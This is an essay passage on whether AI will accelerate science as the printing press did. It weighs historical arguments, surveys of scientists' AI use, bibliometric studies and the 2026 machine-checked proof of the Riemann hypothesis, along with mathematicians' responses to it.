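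Yiu and colleagues tested this by comparing models with children and adults. In one task, the participant has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve, and can choose a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent. People associate the lid with coffee, but only the pot would work. Children aged three to seven chose the object that worked in 85 percent of such problems, and adults in 96 percent. When asked which object went best with the usual tool, where the right answer was the associated object, children scored 88 percent and adults 85 percent. The language models did almost as well as people on this second question, but much worse at finding a substitute that worked, where they tended to pick the lid.

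Another experiment used a virtual machine that lights up and plays music when the right blocks are on it. Four-year-olds worked out which blocks mattered by trying them. The researchers then gave several language models written descriptions of the children's trials, and the models struggled to work out the rule. The comparison is a little unfair, since the children chose their own trials and watched the results, while the models only read about them. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are a poor guide to what current ones can do.

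In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues extended the comparison to markets and bureaucracies. A market price condenses many details about production into one number that buyers can use without knowing those details. In their view, a large model similarly condenses more text and pictures than anyone could go through into a usable summary, and loses some of the detail.

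If Farrell and colleagues are right, AI models are most accurate about what is common in their training data and least accurate about what is rare or new, because developers train them to do well on average. This is a weakness in science, where the rare case is often the interesting one. Scientists who all rely on the same few models might also come to think more alike. Farrell and colleagues suggest building groups of models with different perspectives that debate one another, and using models to find gaps between fields of expertise.

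Farrell and colleagues also expect the effect of AI on science to depend on institutions. They write that science relied on coffee houses, fast mail, journals and peer review as well as on print. Societies used editors and libel laws to limit the harm print could do, and these existed only because people worked for them over a long time. This is close to Johns's argument that people had to build the trust readers placed in books. Farrell and colleagues also write that writers and publishers have always needed each other while wanting to pay each other less, and they worry that a few companies that own the large models could keep most of the gains.

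This view is weakest in its claim that models only pass knowledge on. Farrell and colleagues allowed that an artificial system might one day find things out for itself, but in 2025 they thought existing systems were very far from doing so. That judgment is now out of date, at least in mathematics. By the time Patel changed his forecast, AI systems had proved long-standing conjectures without any written proofs of them to imitate.

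Farrell and Shalizi have since restated the position in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They still call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, but they concede that their approach plays down uses of AI such as predicting how proteins fold. A model could pass on knowledge, as print does, and also make discoveries, which a press cannot do. Classing models with print is therefore more useful for thinking about how researchers will share results than for predicting how many results AI will produce.

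### Print as a contrast with AI

Former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger, former Google head Eric Schmidt and computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher compared AI with print mainly to show how the two differ. Their essay, *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, appeared in The Wall Street Journal in February 2023, a few months after the chatbot's release. In their account, the press let scholars quickly replicate and share each other's findings, and the resulting spread of information "generated the scientific method". People built up knowledge step by step, and could test and teach each step.

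They thought generative AI worked in the opposite way. A model takes in billions of items and answers within seconds, but its users cannot see which sources or reasons produced the answer. They concluded that such AI "furthers human knowledge but not human understanding". When they asked ChatGPT for six references on Kissinger's thoughts about technology, it gave a plausible list, but only one title was real, and its date was wrong.

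They also noted that the same question could get a different answer on another day or after a small change in wording. This may be their best point for a comparison with print, because Erasmus's readers could all correct the same line of the same page, while two people who question a chatbot may have no common text to correct.

Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher expected AI to bring breakthroughs on traditional scientific problems, and thought that AI and human reason together would be a more powerful means of discovery than human reason alone. But they worried that people would accept AI's answers without being able to question them.

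However, they make print look better than it was. Eisenstein herself considered printing only one of the causes of modern science. Printed books also often gave people answers without understanding. Many users of the Alfonsine Tables, for example, could not follow the arithmetic and trusted ready-made planetary positions instead. But a more skilled astronomer could go back to the tables and redo the calculation, which ChatGPT's users had no comparable way to do in 2023.

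Since then chatbots have become able to search the web and link to their sources, although Farrell and Shalizi agree that much of what happens inside a model remains obscure. That obscurity matters more for a bare prediction, which a reader can only test, than for a mathematical proof, where a reader can check every step without knowing how the model produced it.

### Objections to the comparison

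Sonja Drimmer, a historian of art and of the book, objects to the first half of the analogy. In *The Printing Press Democratized Knowledge*, Drimmer (2025) calls her title a slogan and names Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the people who repeat it. She complains that these people rarely specify what AI will do, and instead rely on the good reputation of the press and assume that AI will have a similarly good effect.

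Drimmer then disputes the slogan's use of "printing press" and "democratization". If "printing press" means pressing an image onto a surface, people in ancient Mesopotamia already did that with carved seals. If it means Gutenberg's machine, the machine could have achieved nothing without paper, roads, waterways, customers and people who could already read. Democratization means giving more people political power, but the press made a product cheaper, and much of what it printed was nonsense.

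She is right about the slogan, but most of this criticism doesn't weaken Eisenstein's argument about science, which never depended on the general public. Drimmer's list of what a press needs around it is a more serious challenge, because it applies to scholarly books as much as to popular ones.

*Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023), a post on the blog New Savanna, makes a related complaint about Schmidt, the biographer Walter Isaacson and the economist Tyler Cowen. It calls the press a bad analogy for AI and says ChatGPT had a more coherent grasp of the press's role in history than any of the three. The title alone is a fair correction to the claim that print generated the scientific method.

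Palmer accepts the comparison with print but thinks writers on AI apply it to the wrong thing. People in Silicon Valley ask her whether they have lived through six Gutenberg revolutions, ten years apart. She answers that "we're having one Gutenberg revolution: the computer", in an interview with the magazine Asterisk that Raven quotes in *all iterations of the same one fundamental technological change*. On this view, personal computers, the internet, phones, social media and generative AI are stages of a single change.

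Palmer (2023), in *We are an information revolution species*, describes how print developed in stages, from bulky Bibles in 1450 to pocket-sized books forty years later and networks of pamphleteers and news riders twenty years after that. She is optimistic about AI in this essay and expects students to make films as easily as they now write papers. But she writes that "policy is everything", and thinks that whether people benefit depends on choices about things like copyright and safety nets.

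If Palmer is right, Dewar in 1998 and today's writers on AI are describing the same revolution at different stages, and anyone who dates it from ChatGPT will credit AI with effects that were already coming. Her view is hard to test because historians can always define a revolution more broadly, but it is a useful warning against comparing a few years of AI with two centuries of print.

She also gave Dwarkesh Patel an example of how indirect the path was over those two centuries. By her estimate, about two dozen people could read Lucretius's poem when Poggio found it. Some 30,000 could read it later, in printed editions with footnotes and marginal notes that explained hard words. Medical students could then read Lucretius on atoms and wonder whether atoms had something to do with disease, although nobody in Petrarch's circle had been trying to start a revolution in science.

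Optimists can reasonably reply that a precedent needs only to show that a new information technology can speed up discovery, even if it did so slowly, with help and in ways no one expected. The Economist claimed no more than this when it called the idea that AI might transform scientific practice "feasible" and named the willingness and skill of scientists as the main barrier. Optimists can even use Drimmer's list to support their case. Early printers had to wait for buyers, and scholars took generations to form the habit of publishing, whereas universities, journals and laboratories already exist as AI arrives.

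The precedent of the printing press is evidence against the claim that such an acceleration in research is impossible, but it is little help in estimating how likely one is. China and Korea are also precedents, and they had printing for centuries without a scientific revolution.

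## Whether AI changes research in the ways printing did

How much the history of print can tell us about AI depends on whether the two affect research in the same way. Print gave scholars access to existing work, kept it intact, and helped distant readers correct it. AI does something similar in each case, though some of the parallels are closer than others. Unlike the press, it also produces findings of its own. The evidence comes from studies of AI rather than printing, so most of the parallels with Eisenstein are inferences from those studies, not claims the researchers made.

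### Access to existing work

Eisenstein's scholar gained from having many different books in one room, where he could check them against each other. An AI model can give researchers access to a far larger collection. In an early demonstration described by Google DeepMind (2024), its Gemini model found the relevant papers in a pool of 200,000 and extracted specific data from them within a day. An enthusiast writing for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences adds that almost nobody is an expert in both genomics and high-energy physics, but an AI system can draw on both at once.

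Scientists already use AI heavily for this sort of work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analyzed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. These scientists were probably keener on AI than most scientists, because they had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

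The parallel with printing is inexact because a scientist reading an AI summary sees only what the model included, whereas a scholar with twenty books saw the contradictions himself. If the summary hides a disagreement between two papers, the scientist misses the kind of conflict that prompted Brahe's work. Liao and colleagues found that scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of their requests, though the scientists may have checked other answers outside the chat.

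Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain about what they gain from AI. Those who reported a net time saving put it at just under seven hours a week on average, and most of that time went back into research. But 41 percent of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk.

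These are scientists' own estimates, and several of the study's authors work for Google, which sells AI. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent AI users. Among those who saved time, 46 percent spent more than a quarter of it checking what the AI had produced, which reduces the gain.

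The backlog of untested hypotheses has a precedent in astronomy, where Brahe found errors in the printed tables long before he had the measurements to correct them. Better access speeds up only part of the work. If testing takes half of a project's time, doing everything else instantly would only double the pace. It is also unclear how good the untested hypotheses are, since Codreanu told Gamble that the team had not looked at their quality (*The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026).

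### Fixity and machine-checked proofs

AI appears to undo fixity, the staying power that print gave to a text. One reader of Eisenstein objects that a language model takes in huge amounts of text and produces so many altered versions that the originals may get lost. If learning advances quickly only when texts stay the same, as Eisenstein thought, then these altered versions could slow it down. People might come to distrust everything they read and have no stable texts to build on together.

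The objection that chatbots corrupt knowledge as scribes did is right about much of what they produce, but it is weaker when applied to the sources. A scribe's original wore out, whereas the papers a language model learned from remain unchanged, and a reader who doubts its summary can open them. Errors would build up as they did in scribal copying only if researchers stopped checking the papers and built on summaries of summaries.

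Mathematics now has machine-checked proofs, which offer something stronger than fixity. The author writes out every step in a formal language such as Lean, including the steps that an ordinary proof leaves for a trained reader to fill in. Referees may miss a mistake in an ordinary proof, but a program called a kernel accepts a step only if it follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms and earlier steps. Anyone who has the file can run the check again.

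The most famous example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found the proof with the company's model Claude. He released it on November 20, 2026, as about 17 million lines of Lean. The people who use and maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, Mathlib, certified it the next day.

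The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how the proof was checked. Experts had already vetted Mathlib's formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code successfully, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof.

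Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that one of these checkers checked the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein published the scripts for his own checks in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) so that anyone could repeat them. Both mathematicians ran their checks with Claude Code, a programming agent from the company whose model found the proof. That would be a problem if the agent had decided whether the proof was correct, but separate checking programs did that.

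On November 25, a version of about 76,000 lines appeared, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's checks confirmed it too. Anyone building on the result can now start from the shorter proof.

Print could guarantee only that two readers had the same proof, not that it was correct. Astronomers comparing the rival editions of Flamsteed's catalogue had to judge the men behind them, whereas a mathematician with two Lean files can test both. Johns argued that people had to build trust in books, and they still had to build some of the trust in formal proofs. No program can confirm that a formal statement means what mathematicians intend, so experts had to read it. Formal checking also has a narrow range. Codreanu told Hall that a proof can be checked against formal rules, but researchers have to test a predicted protein function in a living system.

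### Correction and the pace of progress

Printing helped scholars correct books because a reader who found a mistake could report it to everyone with the same edition. AI can now help readers look for mistakes. On the day Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted another, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) says that readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft within hours.

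In *Could AI slow science?* (July 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that such uses will outweigh the errors and clutter that AI adds. They write that the number of papers published each year grew 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed by every available measure. They cite a survey in which Collison and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked scientists to compare Nobel-winning discoveries from different decades. The scientists rated the older ones about as highly as the newer ones, although far more people and money had gone into the newer ones.

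Narayanan and Kapoor think the growth in the number of papers may be slowing science. A scientist can read only so many papers a year, so as more are published, readers stick to already famous ones, and an unusual idea is more likely to go unnoticed. Universities also reward scientists for publishing often, which favors safe projects. If AI makes papers easier to write, both problems get worse. They compare using AI to produce more papers to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

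They also worry about mistakes. Even before generative AI, machine learning had led to errors in more than 600 papers across 30 fields. Reviewers seldom examine a paper's code, and researchers often don't share it. The system of correction Eisenstein described worked only when readers could see the figures they were correcting, and in much computational research readers can't see what they would need to check.

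Narayanan and Kapoor use the printing press to show that early predictions about a technology can be badly wrong. The Catholic Church welcomed the press, expecting printed Bibles to strengthen its authority, but printers went on to spread the Reformation. This is a fair warning against assuming that the effects of AI are obvious. It doesn't favor pessimism about science, though, because unexpected effects could help or harm research, and the press did help astronomers.

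Their other historical example is weaker. They argue that AI may keep bad theories alive by improving predictions without improving explanations, and compare this with earth-centered astronomy, where astronomers supposedly added another small circle whenever a prediction failed. But the ephemerides Gingerich studied used the plain Ptolemaic system, which suggests that astronomers did not keep adding circles. They are right that Copernicus's system did not win acceptance by being more accurate. But Kepler found his ellipses by working from Brahe's much better measurements, so greater precision can also expose a bad theory.

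Some evidence suggests that AI pushes scientists toward familiar questions. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that AI use was associated with greater impact for scientists but a narrower focus for science as a whole. The study cannot show that AI is the cause. Speaking to the radio station WKMS (2026), co-author James Evans described "a narrowing of science" around what the tools can do. About half of the scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work.

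A later study found little sign that research topics have narrowed since chatbots arrived. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, analyzed the full text of about 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 in computer science, mathematics, physics, health sciences and life sciences. They looked for changes in trend after 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. To measure the variety of topics, they drew random pairs of papers from each year and scored how much their wording differed, from 0 (complete overlap) to 1 (no overlap). The average score would fall if scientists were concentrating on fewer topics.

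| What Bekkerman and colleagues measured | What happened after 2022 |
|---|---|
| Use of 14,484 common words | 796 surged, 199 declined, and 71 (such as "delve") rose and then fell |
| Variety of words within a paper | No significant change of trend in any field |
| Share of technical terms | Kept rising in all five fields |
| Variety of topics | Flat in mathematics and physics; kept falling in computer science, as it had since 2015; fell in health and life sciences, mostly because of standard publishing text |
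| References per paper | Grew faster in health and life sciences, and leveled off in computer science and physics |
| Authors per paper | Kept rising, and rose faster in computer science papers from Asia |
| Number of papers | Grew faster in computer science and physics |

These results are evidence against the fear that AI has already made scientific writing uniform or empty. They are weaker evidence about discovery, because papers with great results and papers with trivial ones can have similar words, sections and references. The faster growth in the number of papers fits the first half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but the study did not measure progress, so it cannot test the second half.

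The data end in 2025, so they cover only three years after ChatGPT's release and miss the major mathematical results of 2026. A similar count of European books in 1480 would have found mostly old works. A reader could have correctly concluded that printing had not yet transformed science, but would have been wrong to expect the same of the next two centuries.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has aged in the same way. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that they were discussing AI much like the language models of July 2025, while the company leaders they were answering meant very different future systems. AI's results in mathematics in 2026 give that reply some support. But more capable models don't give scientists more time to read or change what universities reward.

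### Copying findings and producing them

The printing press could only copy what people had already found. AI also spreads existing knowledge, which is why Gopnik and her colleagues class it with print, but it now produces new results too. Torres notes that in October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt. Alpöge's proof, by contrast, took months of work with an expert guiding the model.

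Outside mathematics, AI more often produces candidates for testing. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Robin, a system from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse that identified a possible treatment for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. Robin did in hours the reading and analysis that would usually take a team weeks or months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* places the clearest breakthroughs in fields that already had good data, such as structural biology, and cautions that experiments remain slow and expensive.

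Because of this difference, AI could change research more than the precedent of print suggests. After printing spread, the pace of discovery still depended on how many people were observing, calculating and theorizing. Printing made those people better informed, and perhaps encouraged more people to take up science, but it could not do their work. Where AI can do that work, research can grow with the supply of computers instead of the supply of trained scientists, and each result can be used to produce the next. Knowledge might then build up much faster than it did after Gutenberg, at least in fields where computers can also check the results.

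Printing presses spread knowledge but did not make discoveries themselves, which weakens the inference from print to AI. Dittmar's university payrolls are evidence about what happened when scholars could get books more cheaply, not about how well a machine can prove theorems. Anyone who expects AI to speed up science mainly by making discoveries therefore has to argue from AI's own record. Someone who expects it to help mainly by spreading knowledge can still appeal to print, but has less reason to expect a faster pace than print brought.

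Many mathematicians deny that the number of solved problems is the right measure of progress. On September 11, 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog under the title *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major open problems. But they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and think AI companies are harming mathematics by using famous problems as a benchmark.

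The medalists argue that a famous problem used to be a good test because nobody could solve it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas, until a student could learn them from a textbook. A company that rushes to announce a solution gets the answer without that work, and the medalists fear that ideas will be lost if nobody takes them up. In Eisenstein's terms, the results would survive, but the next generation would have trouble adding to them.

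Narayanan and Kapoor tell a story that supports this fear, from long before AI could prove anything difficult. As a graduate student, the mathematician William Thurston proved many of the main theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Other mathematicians then left the field, although plenty of interesting questions remained. Thurston's write-ups were hard to follow, and newcomers saw little credit left to win. Decades later, he thought few people understood the subject as well as its researchers once had.

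The Riemann proof shows that AI can now produce an answer that people are far from understanding. Alpöge released no version for human readers, and according to Torres, he said written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein drafted a 265-page guide within two days with help from three AI systems, but the guide relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. He would hardly have got so far so fast without AI, so AI may also help people understand the proofs it produces.

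By mid-September more than 7,000 people had signed the declaration, but not everyone was persuaded. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies that mathematicians routinely use theorems they do not fully understand, and that they could build on machine-checked proofs in the same way. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees with the medalists about understanding but also blames mathematicians, because their institutions have long rewarded publishing more papers.

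Nguyen is right that mathematicians can use a theorem without following its proof, so results could keep accumulating even if understanding fell behind. Whether that would be enough depends on the field. Narayanan and Kapoor, who share much of the medalists' concern, concede that pure mathematics is an extreme case because understanding is its whole purpose. People who forecast the weather or make new materials mostly want something that works.
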